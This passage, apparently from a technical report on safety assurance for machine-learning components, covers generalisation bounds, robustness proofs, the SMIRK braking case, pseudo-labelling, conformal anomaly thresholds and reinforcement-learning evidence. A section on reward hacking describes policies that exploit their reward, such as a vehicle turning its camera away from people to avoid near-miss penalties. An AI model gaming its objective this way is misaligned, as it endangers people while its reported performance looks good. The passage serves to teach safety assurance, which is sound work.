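| Finding dents in aircraft | 7 million | 28,372 | 15 |
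| Transcribing air traffic control speech | 310 million | About 1 million | 90 |

A model that guesses blindly among ten classes has a loss of about 2.3, so the bounds for the two larger networks are useless, even though they are mathematically correct. A developer could truthfully report that the measured gap was below the bound, as EASA's objectives specify, but the report would provide no information about safety. The consortium estimates that a tight bound for networks like these would require more than a billion training examples.

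Smaller networks have tighter bounds but are less accurate. When the consortium cut a clothing classifier down to about 425,000 parameters, one bound fell from 14.4 to 0.8, and test accuracy fell from 91% to 89%.

A tight generalisation bound can also limit the wrong quantity. The ACAS Xu network estimates a score for each possible manoeuvre, and the system recommends the one with the lowest score. Two scores may differ by only 1%, so small errors can change the advice. A bound on the average error in the scores therefore does not guarantee the right manoeuvre. Like the zero-failure bound, a generalisation bound requires independent examples. For now, a held-out test is better evidence for a large network, and a generalisation bound is worth calculating mainly for a small network with plenty of data.

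### Proving robustness

A test covers only a sample of inputs. Alongside tests, the York method allows robustness verification, a kind of proof that covers every permitted version of an image, such as all those with pixels up to 2% brighter or darker.

To check a requirement exactly, a solver can represent the network's calculations as constraints and search for a permitted image that breaks the requirement. Many networks use neurons that are either on or off for a given input. In the worst case, each of these neurons doubles the number of combinations the solver must consider, so thirty of them give about a billion.

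Abstract interpretation takes less computation because it tracks ranges instead of exact values. In a toy example, the brightness x of one pixel lies between 0.4 and 0.6. One neuron computes a = 2x, another computes b = x + 0.3, and the model reports a person if a − b is positive. Since a − b equals x − 0.3, which is never below 0.1, the model always reports a person. The simplest range method calculates the ranges of a and b separately, getting 0.8 to 1.2 for a and 0.7 to 0.9 for b. Because it does not account for the fact that both neurons depend on the same pixel, its lower bound for a − b is −0.1, and the proof fails. More elaborate methods track some of these dependencies but take more computation.

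Any proof that such a method finds is sound, but a model may still be robust if the method finds none. The MLEAP Consortium reports that most provable properties are local, holding only around particular inputs, and that proofs over the whole operating domain are possible only for models with few inputs. It also found that many tools scale badly and that most are still academic, with a few industrial products emerging. Numalis, a consortium member, sells one of those products. The consortium recommends combining proofs with statistical tests and field trials.

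Researchers compare tools for verifying neural networks in an annual competition. In the 2025 contest, eight teams ran their tools on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). The teams used hardware of equal cost and fixed their settings before the organisers released the final test problems. Standard file formats for networks and requirements make such comparisons possible, but they don't help an engineer express "a worker half hidden by a pallet" as a range of pixel values, which is often the harder part.

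### SMIRK, a complete safety case

Borg and colleagues relied on tests for SMIRK, judging them much more mature than proofs for a network of its size, about 7.5 million parameters. SMIRK decides whether to brake in five steps:

1. Radar detects an object ahead, and software calculates the time to collision.
2. If that time is under four seconds, a neural network looks for a pedestrian in the latest camera image.
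3. If it finds one, an anomaly detector checks that part of the image against what it learned in training.
4. Hand-written rules reject absurd results, such as a flying pedestrian.
5. If the combined confidence is high enough, the car brakes at full power.

The team limited the operating domain to driving at up to 70 km/h on a rural road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line. The hazards are a missed pedestrian and "ghost braking", an emergency stop for something that isn't a person. Borg and colleagues judged that either could be fatal. A driver can still brake for a pedestrian the system has missed, but can do nothing about an unwanted emergency stop.

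SMIRK's requirements came largely from earlier research. For example, the team took its 93% detection target from an illustration by Hawkins and colleagues, then checked that it worked in their simulator. The argument for the target would have been stronger if the team had started from the hazard.

The final verification used 208,884 images:

| Measure | Limit | Neural network alone | With anomaly detector |
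|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m, as a share of all images | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five frames with two or more misses | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The first row looks worse than it is because its figures are divided by the number of all images, including those without pedestrians. When only images with a detected or missed pedestrian are counted, the detection rate is 99.9% for the network alone and 98% with the anomaly detector. A detection counts as false if the drawn box and the correct one overlap by less than half of the area they cover together. Some "false" detections were therefore distant children with badly fitting boxes, and braking for them would have been right.

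In the last row, the written requirement allows 1% of five-frame runs to have more than one miss, but the results use a limit of 3%. The complete system's rate was 2.3%, which meets the looser limit but not the written one, although Borg and colleagues conclude that the system met every requirement.

The anomaly detector was necessary because the network made too many false detections without it. It rejected all the cubes and pyramids that the testers put in the car's way, but it also raised the number of missed pedestrians within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. The overall miss rate was 3.2%, but about 92% of the extra misses involved one figure, a male construction worker. None of the three figures in the training data was a construction worker, so his clothing may have looked unfamiliar. SMIRK also continues to treat an object as an anomaly once it has rejected it, so a wrong rejection is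 permanent.

The team then tested the whole system in simulated drives. Combining the possible positions, speeds, angles and pedestrian figures gave 2,430 situations with a pedestrian. They chose 25 that covered every pair of values, and added 13 drives with other objects. SMIRK began braking as early as possible in all 25 and never braked for the other objects. It also passed when the testers varied the numerical values by up to 10%.

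The car still hit the pedestrian in two of the 25 drives. In one, the pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away while it was travelling at 16 metres a second, and braking barely slowed it. In the other, the pedestrian started 15 metres away, and the car slowed from 11 to about 3 metres a second before hitting them. In both drives, the car met the requirement, which was to brake when a collision was imminent.

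Under the zero-failure bound, 25 successful drives would show only that SMIRK fails to brake in less than about 11% of cases, even if the drives were a random sample of real use, which they were not. The 208,884 images show only three people. If each person counts as one test of whether SMIRK recognises someone it has never seen, three successes give an upper bound of 63% on the failure rate.

The simulator limits the evidence further. Apart from drifting clouds, a scene contains only what the team puts there, and the only non-human object in the training data was a cylinder. All pedestrians gave the same radar signal. The anomaly detector was so unreliable at close range that the team switched it off for anything nearer than 10 metres. Borg and colleagues expect the requirements to carry over to a real car, but say the work on data and deployment would have to change most. They warn that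 nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

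## Evidence with few or no labels

SMIRK's simulator supplied a label for every image, but most projects have more images than anyone can label. The invented vehicle's camera detector learned partly from pseudo-labels, and its anomaly detector learned without labels. A team can still take such frozen components through the common process, but it needs correct answers from outside the training data to test them against.

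### Self-training step by step

Researchers call this use of pseudo-labels self-training. Zhaksylyk, Imasheva and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised vs. adversarially pre-trained pseudo-label generators*, describe a simple form that looks for tumours in microscope images:

1. Train a first model, the teacher, on the labelled images.
2. Run the teacher on the unlabelled images. For each one it gives a number p between 0 and 1, its confidence that the image shows a tumour.
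3. Keep an image only if p is at least 0.85 or at most 0.15, and turn p into a definite pseudo-label, "tumour" or "no tumour".
4. Train a second model, the student, on both sets, so as to reduce

L = L_people + λ × L_pseudo

L_people is the student's average error on the labels that people assigned, and L_pseudo is its average disagreement with the pseudo-labels. The number λ sets how much the pseudo-labels count. Some teams then use the student as the next teacher and repeat the procedure.

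Unlabelled images can help only if their distribution is related to the labels. *Revisiting consistency for semi-supervised semantic segmentation* (2021) lists the usual assumptions that similar inputs have similar labels, at least where examples are plentiful, and that inputs form clusters, each mostly of one class, separated by sparse regions. If these assumptions hold, the boundary between "person" and "pallet" should lie in a sparse region, and unlabelled images show where those regions are. A worker crouching behind a pallet breaks both assumptions, because the image looks much like an image of a pallet but needs a different label.

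Self-training also assumes that confident predictions tend to be correct. *A Survey on Deep Semi-supervised Learning* (2021) warns that unlabelled data can make a model less accurate when such assumptions fail. According to *Self-Training* (2022), another survey, without very strong assumptions about the labels, nobody can guarantee that a semi-supervised method needs fewer labelled examples than a supervised one. A safety case should therefore state the assumptions and include tests of them. For example, for each condition in the operating domain, engineers could count how often two hand-labelled images that the model treats as similar have different labels.

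### Where the wrong labels fall

Suppose the invented vehicle's teacher assigns 20,000 pseudo-labels and gets 5% of them, or 1,000, wrong. Partly hidden people are 4% of the pool, or 800 labels, and the teacher gets 30% of those wrong:

0.30 × 800 = 240

The other 760 errors are among the remaining 19,200 labels, a rate of about 4%. Partly hidden people therefore account for 4% of the labels but 24% of the errors.

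An engineer who checks 300 randomly chosen labels will find about 15 errors and correctly report an error rate near 5%. Only about 12 of those labels will be for partly hidden people, which is too few to estimate the error rate for that group precisely. If the engineer draws all 300 from that group, about 90 will be wrong, and the estimated error rate of about 30% will be accurate to within about five percentage points.

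A stricter confidence threshold may not help, because if the hand-labelled images contained few hidden workers, the teacher can confidently label them as pallets. The threshold may also remove correct labels for difficult images, leaving fewer hidden workers in the pool. Engineers should therefore measure both the precision of the pseudo-labels, which is the share that are right, and their recall, which is the share of real objects that received a correct label. *Learning Adaptive Pseudo-Label Selection for Semi-Supervised 3D Object Detection* (2025) reports both on KITTI, a set of driving scenes. Its method of choosing pseudo-labels beat an earlier one by 1.7 points in precision and 15.2 points in recall.

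Scattered mistakes do less damage than systematic ones. If most of the 240 errors involve workers whose legs are out of sight, the student learns to classify such workers as not people. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019) showed that a network can overfit to its own incorrect pseudo-labels, which is called confirmation bias. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) found that the bias worsens with fewer labels, and that after an early stage, further training corrected the wrong pseudo-labels only slightly.

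*Prediction-Powered Semi-Supervised Learning with Online Power Tuning* (2025) describes the danger for a minority group. If trusted labels are scarce and pseudo-labels abundant, the model learns the errors in the pseudo-labels, and the trusted labels have almost no effect. The formula that Zhaksylyk and colleagues use gives some protection because it averages each set separately, so a large pool can't dominate through size alone. Merging the two sets removes that protection.

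### Groups that lose while the average improves

Zhu, Luo and Liu (2021), in *The Rich Get Richer*, derived a bound that shows how this happens. For definite pseudo-labels and independent examples, it is approximately

E ≤ e × N_U/N + √(2 ln(4/δ) / N)

E is the student's error rate and e is the teacher's. N_U is the number of pseudo-labelled examples, N is the number of all examples, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. Adding pseudo-labelled data shrinks the second term of the bound but not the first, so a group gains only if the benefit of more examples outweighs the harm from wrong labels. For partly hidden people, e starts at 0.30.

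To measure the effect on a group, Zhu and colleagues use a benefit ratio:

(accuracy with pseudo-labels − accuracy without) / (accuracy if people had labelled everything − accuracy without)

A ratio of 1 means that pseudo-labels worked as well as human labels, and a negative ratio means that they did harm. Here are invented figures for the vehicle:

| | Without pseudo-labels | With pseudo-labels | If people had labelled everything | Benefit ratio |
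|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partly hidden people | 70% | 66% | 90% | −0.2 |
| Everything else | 96% | 98% | 98.5% | 0.8 |

Overall accuracy rises from 95.0% to 96.7%, so a team that looked only at the average would call the pseudo-labels a success.

Zhu and colleagues observed the same pattern in real data. In a test on everyday photographs with 185 labels, accuracy rose for cars and fell for dogs. In a second test, which used online comments mentioning different races, three of eight groups had negative benefit ratios with 400 labels, but none did after the researchers doubled the labels and balanced the data. The vehicle's engineers could likewise spend their labelling budget on images of partly hidden people rather than on more images chosen at random.

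### Pseudo-labels in a pathology laboratory

*Semi-supervised learning for automated perineural invasion detection* (Alkhan, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) used self-training to find cancer that grows along nerves, a sign of a poor outlook in several cancers. A teacher model learned from 150 microscope slides labelled by experts. It then labelled parts of 90 more slides, and the team kept only the labels with a confidence above 0.9. Another 112 slides had boxes as rougher labels.

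The team reports F1, which combines the precision P and recall R of the finished model's detections as 2PR/(P + R). The table gives results for the Virchow-2 network on 45 expert-labeled test slides.

| Training data | F1 | False detections per slide |
|---|---|---|
| 262 slides, no pseudo-labels | 0.740 | 5.64 |
| 90 pseudo-labelled slides added | 0.804 | 3.80 |
| The same, after people reviewed and corrected the labels | 0.832 | 2.51 |

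Most of the gain in F1 came from the extra slides, but human review accounted for 41% of the fall in false detections. The original labels included too few examples of certain harmless structures, such as small blood vessels. The model misclassified these structures as diseased nerves even at high confidence thresholds, so people had to add the missing examples.

However, Virchow-2 became worse at finding ordinary nerves, with F1 falling from 0.832 to 0.756. For a second network, UNI, F1 on the main task hardly changed, from 0.826 to 0.829, while false detections rose from 2.22 to 3.42 per slide. The 45 test slides came from the 150 expert-labelled slides that the paper lists as the teacher's training data. Unless the team withheld the test slides from the teacher, the pseudo-labels contain some information about the test, and the gain may look larger than it is.

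### What an independent test set needs

Pseudo-labelled images can't serve as a test, even if a team sets some aside, because scores against them measure agreement with the labelling model. Suppose one student copies the hypothetical teacher exactly and another makes no mistakes. Against the pseudo-labels, the copy scores 100%, but the perfect student scores 95% overall and only 70% on partly hidden people. A team relying on this test would choose the worse student.

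The final version of the vehicle's detector needs a test set that meets these conditions:

- The team draws the images at random from the conditions of use, before any confidence filter removes the difficult ones.
- Neither the images nor neighbouring frames appear in the data that trained the teacher or the student.
- People draw the boxes without seeing the teacher's boxes, which they might otherwise accept too easily.
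- The set contains enough partly hidden people to give them a result of their own. By the zero-failure bound, the 95% requirement takes about 60 independent people without a miss, and more if the detector misses any.
- Some of the answers come from a source other than the vehicle's camera, because a person looking at the same image may overlook the same worker. Engineers could use an overhead camera or stage scenes in which they know where everyone is standing.

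In medicine, labels can sometimes be derived from existing written reports. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Optimizing Diagnosis in Prostate Cancer* summarises a study in which Bosma and colleagues used radiologists' reports to generate pseudo-labels for prostate scans. They tested the resulting model on patients from another hospital, where tissue samples had shown who had significant cancer. They measured the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with significant cancer a higher score than one without. Adding pseudo-labels raised this chance from 0.78 to 0.86 with 100 manual labels, but only from 0.87 to 0.89 with 3,050.

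Even human labels may not be independent enough. Klees, Heller and Rottmann (2026), in *Open-Vocabulary Models and Label Propagation*, trained detectors on KITTI's original human labels and on pseudo-labels. They tested the detectors against the original labels and against a newer, more complete set in which at least 11 people had checked each object. The scores below are for one detector, YOLOv8-L, on a scale from 0 to 100 that penalises missed and false detections.

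| Labels used in training | Score against the original labels | Score against the new labels |
|---|---|---|
| Original human labels | 77.7 | 21.7 |
| Pseudo-labels, with people labelling 10% of images | 31.1 | 28.2 |
| Pseudo-labels, with people labelling 1% of images | 12.7 | 12.0 |

The detector trained on human labels scores far higher when tested against the original labels, but the one trained on pseudo-labels scores higher against the new labels, provided that people labelled 10% of the images. Klees and colleagues found the same reversal with the two other detectors they tried. This is probably because detectors trained on the original labels also learned KITTI's labelling habits, including which objects to leave out, and this raised their scores on the original test labels. Klees and colleagues conclude that comparing two sets of labels fairly requires a third, independent set. Human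 labels stayed ahead on Cityscapes, a second driving dataset, whichever labels were used for testing, so the reversal is not a general argument for pseudo-labels.

### Pretraining on unlabelled data

In self-supervised pretraining, a network first learns from unlabelled data through a task that the data themselves provide, and then learns from labelled data. In a common version, software makes two altered copies of each image, for instance by cropping, flipping or recolouring it. The network converts each copy into a list of numbers, and training makes the lists similar for copies of the same image and dissimilar for copies of different images. Zhaksylyk and colleagues did this with 347,884 unlabelled pieces of tissue images, then froze the network and trained a single final layer on labelled pieces.

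The choice of alterations is in effect an unstated requirement, because it determines what the network learns to ignore. Zhaksylyk and colleagues changed the colours because hospitals stain tissue differently. If the vehicle's engineers did the same, their network might learn to ignore the colour of a high-visibility jacket.

A large image count can make a test look stronger than it is. The tissue test set has 34,469 images from 60 patients, but 34,030 of them come from just 18 patients. One of the three labelled sources contributes only six images of healthy tissue, too few to support a claim about false alarms on images from that source.

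Many teams download a pretrained network instead of training one, and often have no record of its training data. Without that record, they cannot show that the training data excluded their test images or covered their operating domain. EASA asks a developer that reuses a model to compare its original purpose, operating domain and performance with what the new application needs, and to deactivate any functions the application does not use. For an off-the-shelf model, the developer may rely on the supplier's documentation to meet many of the training objectives. If the documentation is inadequate, the developer must meet those objectives itself, and may have no practical way to do so.

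The pathology networks suggest why the training record is useful. Pancreatic tissue made up less than 1% of Virchow-2's pretraining data. Before Alkhan and colleagues added pseudo-labels, the network made 10.4 false detections per pancreatic slide, compared with 5.64 per slide overall. This doesn't prove that the shortage caused the errors, but a team that knew about the shortage would have known to test pancreatic tissue most thoroughly. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) bases the conclusion in its title on an evaluation of ten public pretrained networks.

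A flaw in a pretrained network can also affect everything developers build on it. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) warns that such flaws could spread to many diagnostic tools at once. Similarly, if the vehicle's camera detector and anomaly detector share a pretrained network, they may both fail on the same image, so the engineers can't treat the failures as independent and multiply their rates.

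### Judging clusters without correct answers

Suppose the vehicle's anomaly detector sorts ordinary scenes into clusters, such as clear aisles, loading bays and charging points, and scores a new scene by its distance from the nearest cluster. The engineers never specified the clusters, so they have no correct grouping to compare the detector's clusters with.

Engineers can check whether the clusters are stable by dividing the data in half, clustering each half, and using both results to group a third batch of scenes. The Rand index is the share of scene pairs that both groupings put together or both keep apart. If one grouping of four scenes is {A, B} and {C, D} and the other is {A, B, C} and {D}, they agree on three of the six pairs, for an index of 50%. Random groupings also agree on some pairs, so engineers usually correct for chance. Unstable clusters are a poor basis for a safety claim,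 but stable ones may still be useless, since a method could separate bright scenes from dim ones every time and never distinguish a blocked aisle from a clear one.

Expert review can test whether clusters correspond to differences a person can recognise. A warehouse supervisor might see four images from one cluster and one from another, and try to pick the odd one out. Guessing succeeds one time in five, so a much higher success rate means that the supervisor can tell the clusters apart. It doesn't show that the differences affect safety.

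The most direct evidence comes from injected faults. The engineers could release smoke, tear a flour sack or smear the lens, and count how often the detector raises an alarm. If it responds in 45 of 50 smoke trials, its estimated detection rate is 90% for that kind of smoke, but this doesn't give a rate for a collapsing rack. Staged faults are better than smoke added to an image by software, because the detector may react to traces of the editing in the altered image. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* found that anomaly detectors for industrial inspection can also be right for the wrong reasons, and then systematically miss a wide range of manufacturing defects.

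The training data also need care, because if the "normal" images include a few smoky shifts, the detector may learn to treat smoke as normal. But engineers who remove everything unusual may go too far. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that a half-hidden pedestrian or an emergency stop can be a statistical outlier and still be what the system has to learn from. EASA notes that the operating domain may also be harder to define without labels, because no one has yet marked which conditions vary.

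### An alarm threshold with a known false-alarm rate

An anomaly score has no natural unit, so engineers need a way to choose the threshold that triggers an alarm. Conformal calibration sets this threshold from normal scenes that were not used in training.

Suppose the engineers score 999 such scenes and sort the scores from smallest to largest. They set the alarm to sound whenever a new scene scores above the 990th. If a new normal scene comes from the same conditions, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, ignoring ties. It causes a false alarm only if it takes one of the places from 991 to 1,000:

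10 / 1,000 = 1%

In general, for n calibration scores and a tolerated false-alarm rate α, the threshold is the kth smallest score, where

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

A 1% limit needs at least 99 calibration scores, in which case the threshold is the largest of them.

*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) explains that the limit holds largely regardless of how the detector calculates its scores. The limit does require the calibration scenes and future normal scenes to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. Calibrating only on morning shifts breaks this condition, as does any later drift in the warehouse.

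The limit is also an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected (*Beyond Validity*, 2026). For a particular set of 999 independent scores, the true false-alarm rate will usually be between about 0.5% and 1.7%.

An average false-alarm rate can also hide differences between conditions. If a tenth of the frames come from the night shift, an overall rate of 1% could consist of 0.2% by day and 8.2% at night. Engineers can avoid this by calibrating each condition separately. *Localized anomaly detection with a calorimeter normalizing flow* (2026), a particle-physics study, does this for five energy ranges, which gives a guaranteed limit on the rate in each range. To compare several scores at a false-alarm rate of exactly one in 1,000, the study instead sets the thresholds on the test data, and it notes that these thresholds don't carry the guarantee. A safety team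 that adjusts its alarm after looking at test results also loses the guarantee.

The derivation uses no information about anomalies, so a detector that gave every scene a random score would meet the 1% limit but detect only about 1% of anomalies. Evidence about missed anomalies has to come from injected faults or real incidents.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose the invented detector scores 10,000 frames an hour, of which five show a true anomaly, and it detects 90% of anomalies. In an average hour it produces

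5 × 0.90 = 4.5 real alarms

9,995 × 0.01 ≈ 100 false alarms

If 5 of about 10,000 inputs are anomalies, a detector that finds 90% of anomalies and has a 1% false-alarm rate will raise about 104.5 alarms on average, of which only 4.5, or 4%, are real. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* warns that many false alarms lead to alert fatigue, in which people stop trusting the system.

A lower false-alarm rate means that a larger share of alarms are real. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) describes a detector for attacks on monitored systems, with a threshold that allows about one false alarm every three hours, or one in 1,080 readings when readings arrive every ten seconds. At the same rate per reading, the vehicle would have about nine false alarms an hour, and a third of its alarms would be real if it still detected 90% of anomalies. It would probably detect fewer, because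 a higher threshold usually misses more.

For nine alarms in ten to be real, the vehicle could raise only one false alarm every two hours, or one in about 20,000 frames. A conformal threshold that strict needs at least 19,999 calibration scores. Engineers might do better to require several suspicious frames in a row and measure the resulting false-alarm rate directly, because neighbouring frames are not independent.

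### Limits on detecting unfamiliar inputs

Engineers often want to make the stronger claim that the detector will notice any input unlike the training data, a task called out-of-distribution detection. Normal data alone cannot support this claim. Unless a detector sounds an alarm for every input, some inputs trigger no alarm, and a fault that produces only those inputs will always go unnoticed. More normal data can improve the estimate of the false-alarm rate, but they contain no information about which faults will occur.

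The problem is worse when different situations produce similar inputs. If an image of a worker behind a pallet is almost the same as an image of the pallet alone, a detector that raises an alarm for one will also raise it for the other.

Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, proved several general impossibility theorems but found that some of the theorems' conditions may not hold in practice. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, call the existing theory highly pessimistic, given that such detectors work reasonably well. They distinguish uniform learnability, where the same number of examples must be enough for every case considered, from non-uniform learnability, where the number may vary from case to case. Several negative results become positive under the weaker, non-uniform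 standard, but a team that doesn't know which case it faces still can't calculate how many examples are enough.

Anomaly detectors remain useful in a safety case. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) treats them as a crucial component of autonomous systems because monitoring can show whether design assumptions still hold in operation. But claims about a detector's performance have to be specific. The vehicle's engineers can claim a false-alarm rate per shift and separate detection rates for smoke, spilled flour and a smeared lens, each based on its own trials. For untested hazards, they need protection that doesn't depend on the anomaly detector, such as the laser scanner or a lower top speed.

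## Evidence about sequences of actions in reinforcement learning

The hypothetical vehicle's detectors identify what is in a scene. Its navigation policy chooses the steering and speed, and each choice changes the next scene. In this example, the makers trained the policy in a simulated warehouse and then froze it. Training on drivers' records or among real workers raises further problems. Nobody has a list of correct actions to test the policy against, so most of the evidence has to come from whole trips.

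### Rewards, costs and limits

The setting described earlier, with its states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards, is a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. For the vehicle, the state includes the position and speed of everything nearby. The policy observes only part of this state. For example, a worker behind a rack is part of the state but doesn't appear in the camera image.

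A trajectory, τ, is the sequence of states and actions in one complete run. Its return, R(τ), is the sum of its rewards. Many training methods multiply each reward by a factor that shrinks with time, so later rewards count for less.

A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost at every step, such as 1 for each second the vehicle spends within a metre of a person. C(τ) is the total cost of a trajectory. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the aim as

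maximise E[R(τ)] subject to E[C(τ)] ≤ κ

E is the average over the trajectories that the policy produces, and κ is the highest average cost the designers will accept. Because the cost is separate from the reward, the designers don't have to decide how many prompt deliveries make up for a near miss.

The constraint applies only to the average. Suppose κ is 2 seconds and the vehicle makes 100 trips. On 90 of them it never comes close to anyone, and on each of the other ten it spends 20 seconds within a metre of a worker. The average is 2 seconds, so the policy satisfies the constraint. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) warns that this formulation gives only statistical guarantees and doesn't prohibit individual violations. Designers can set stricter kinds of limit. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier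 Functions* (2025) distinguishes two of them from a limit on the average, and *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) mentions a third, a limit on the average over the worst outcomes. The table applies the average limit and these three to the same 100 trips, using invented values for the limits.

| Kind of limit | Example | Result for the 100 trips |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | At most 2 seconds per trip | Met |
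| Average over the worst outcomes | At most 5 seconds in the worst 10% of trips | Broken: 20 seconds |
| Probability of any violation | At least 95% of trips without a close approach | Broken: 90% |
| Every step | No close approach, ever | Broken on ten trips |

### Why a tester counts trips

A low error rate per action can hide a high error rate per trip. If the vehicle makes ten decisions a second, a one-minute trip contains 600. If each decision had an independent 0.1% chance of causing an incident, the chance of at least one incident in a trip would be

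1 − 0.999⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 45%

Real decisions depend on one another, which makes judging them one at a time even less useful. Entering a narrow aisle at full speed harms nobody at that moment, but it may leave the vehicle with no safe option when a forklift appears at the far end. If they collide, the action an engineer would want to change happened several seconds earlier. As with neighbouring video frames, 600 decisions from one trip are worth far fewer than 600 independent tests, so it is safer to count the whole trip as one test.

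### How a policy earns reward without doing the job

In reward hacking, a policy achieves a high return through behaviour its designers didn't want. This happens because the reward is a rough description of the task, and training favours any behaviour that raises the return.

If the invented vehicle earns a point for each metre it moves towards its shelf and loses nothing for moving away, it can earn more by shuttling back and forth than by making the delivery. If the simulator penalises a near miss only when the camera detector registers the person, the policy may learn to turn the camera away from people, which raises its return while the near misses continue. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a delivery vehicle that learns to drive everywhere in reverse, which could be dangerous depending on how it carries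 its load.

Even a reward that counts the right things can weigh them badly. Yuan (2024), in *Intelligent Decision Making for Autonomous Driving in Dynamic Interactive Environments*, trained a policy to take a scale-model car across a junction without traffic lights. A car going straight on earns 2 points for passing checkpoints and 2 more for reaching its destination. It loses 5 points in a collision and 1.5 if it sits in deadlock until time runs out. Let p be the chance of a collision. Ignoring discounting, minor penalties and any checkpoints passed before a crash, an attempt to cross earns on average

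4(1 − p) − 5p = 4 − 9p

This is better than −1.5 whenever p is below about 61%. If deadlock were the only alternative, a policy that maximised its return would choose a 60% chance of crashing. Yuan's final policy collided in only 0.3% of its simulated test runs, presumably because it could usually find a safer way across. This rate came from counting collisions and could not have been inferred from the return.

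### Plans in place of datasets

Imrie and colleagues, at the University of York, adapted the six-stage York method to reinforcement learning as AMLAS-RL. The scoping stage stays the same. When a policy fully controls a vehicle, the requirements stage needs less translation than it does for a camera detector, because the system requirements already describe what the policy should do. For example, developers can use "stop half a metre short" unchanged. A policy that only steers, while other software brakes, would still need separate requirements. The team also marks any requirement that conflicts with the main goal, so that developers know which violations need a penalty or a separate cost.

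The data stage changes most. The four properties of good data now apply to whatever generates the states, usually a simulator. It must reproduce real dynamics (accuracy), cover the operating domain (completeness) and supply sensor readings like those of the real machine (relevance), and training must return to each kind of situation often enough (balance). Three plans replace the three datasets:

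| Dataset in the York method | Plan in AMLAS-RL | Contents in the York group's vehicle study |
|---|---|---|
| Development data | Training plan: the simulator, how each run starts and ends, what to record | 500 runs at first, with objects in random places, each lasting up to 500 steps |
| Internal test data | Internal test plan: how developers judge their own models | 1,000 random trials |
| Verification data | Verification plan: how an independent team tries to make the policy fail | 500 random trials, 250 that start near an obstacle, and a mathematical model built from 5,000 runs |

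The developers can't see the verification plan while they work, just as they can't see the verification data in the York method. During the learning stage, they log the reward function, which may differ between candidate models. They therefore can't choose between candidates by return, since doubling every reward would double the return without changing the behaviour. At deployment, the log of erroneous behaviour has to include sequences of states, because the cause of a crash may have occurred many steps earlier. Imrie and colleagues acknowledge that their data and learning stages may overlap. The reward influences which states the policy explores, so choosing it in the learning stage changes the data that the previous stage was meant to settle.

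### The York vehicle study

The study concerns a simulated two-wheeled delivery vehicle. It receives 48 range readings, 16 each for the destination, the unsafe zones and an obstacle, and sets the speed of each wheel. It starts with 250 units of energy and uses one per step. Eight unsafe zones could damage the cargo if the vehicle lingers in them, and hitting the obstacle ends the mission. Imrie and colleagues set three requirements:

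- The vehicle reaches its destination before its energy runs out with a probability of at least 0.6.
- It spends no more than 20 steps in unsafe zones.
- It hits the obstacle with a probability of at most 0.1.

| | Internal test (1,000 trials) | General verification (500) | Targeted verification (250) | Model checking (from 5,000 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the destination | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
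| Average steps in unsafe zones | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
| Hit the obstacle | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The developers judged that the internal results met the requirements and handed the model over. The targeted trials began with the vehicle 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues conclude that the vehicle fails the first two requirements in that situation and advise returning to the data stage. The independent plan was useful because 1,000 random trials had not revealed the problem to the developers.

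If 60.2% of missions in the internal results succeeded and 7.56% ended in a collision, about 32% ran out of energy. Successful missions finished with an average of 161 units left, so they took about 89 steps. The vehicle was probably getting stuck somewhere in the missions that ran out of energy, since they lasted 250 steps without reaching the goal. A team might learn more from examining those trajectories than from running another thousand random trials.

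### Do the results support the requirements?

A score of 60.2% looks like a pass, but its 95% confidence interval is

0.602 ± 1.96 × √(0.602 × 0.398 / 1,000)

or about 57% to 63%. The true rate could easily be below 60%. A vehicle with a true rate of 59% would still score at least 60% in about a quarter of such tests. The team would need about 626 successes in 1,000 trials to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is above 60%. If the score stayed at 60.2%, it would need about 160,000 trials.

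The targeted trials also don't prove that the vehicle's success rate falls short of 60% near an obstacle, because the interval for that rate runs from about 51% to 64%. The rise in time spent in unsafe zones, from 15.51 steps to 23.48, is a more striking sign of trouble, although the study doesn't report how much missions vary. The evidence on collisions is better. The interval for the internal result ends near 9%, below the 10% limit, but the interval for the targeted trials extends to about 11%.

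The requirement limits each mission to 20 steps in unsafe zones, so an average across missions can't verify it. If nine missions in ten spent 10 steps there and the tenth spent 70, the average would be 16, even though one mission in ten broke the limit. An average of 15.94 could even mean that 76% of missions spent 21 steps in unsafe zones and the rest spent none. The team needed to count the missions that exceeded 20 steps.

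The reward doesn't contain this limit either. The penalty is 0.1 per step in an unsafe zone, so the total is the same for 40 steps in one mission as for one step in each of 40 missions. The printed formula also has a sign error. It subtracts a value of −10 for a collision, which would give the vehicle 10 points for crashing. The trained vehicle's behaviour suggests that the error is only in the paper, but a reviewer of a real safety case would have to check the code.

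### Probabilistic model checking

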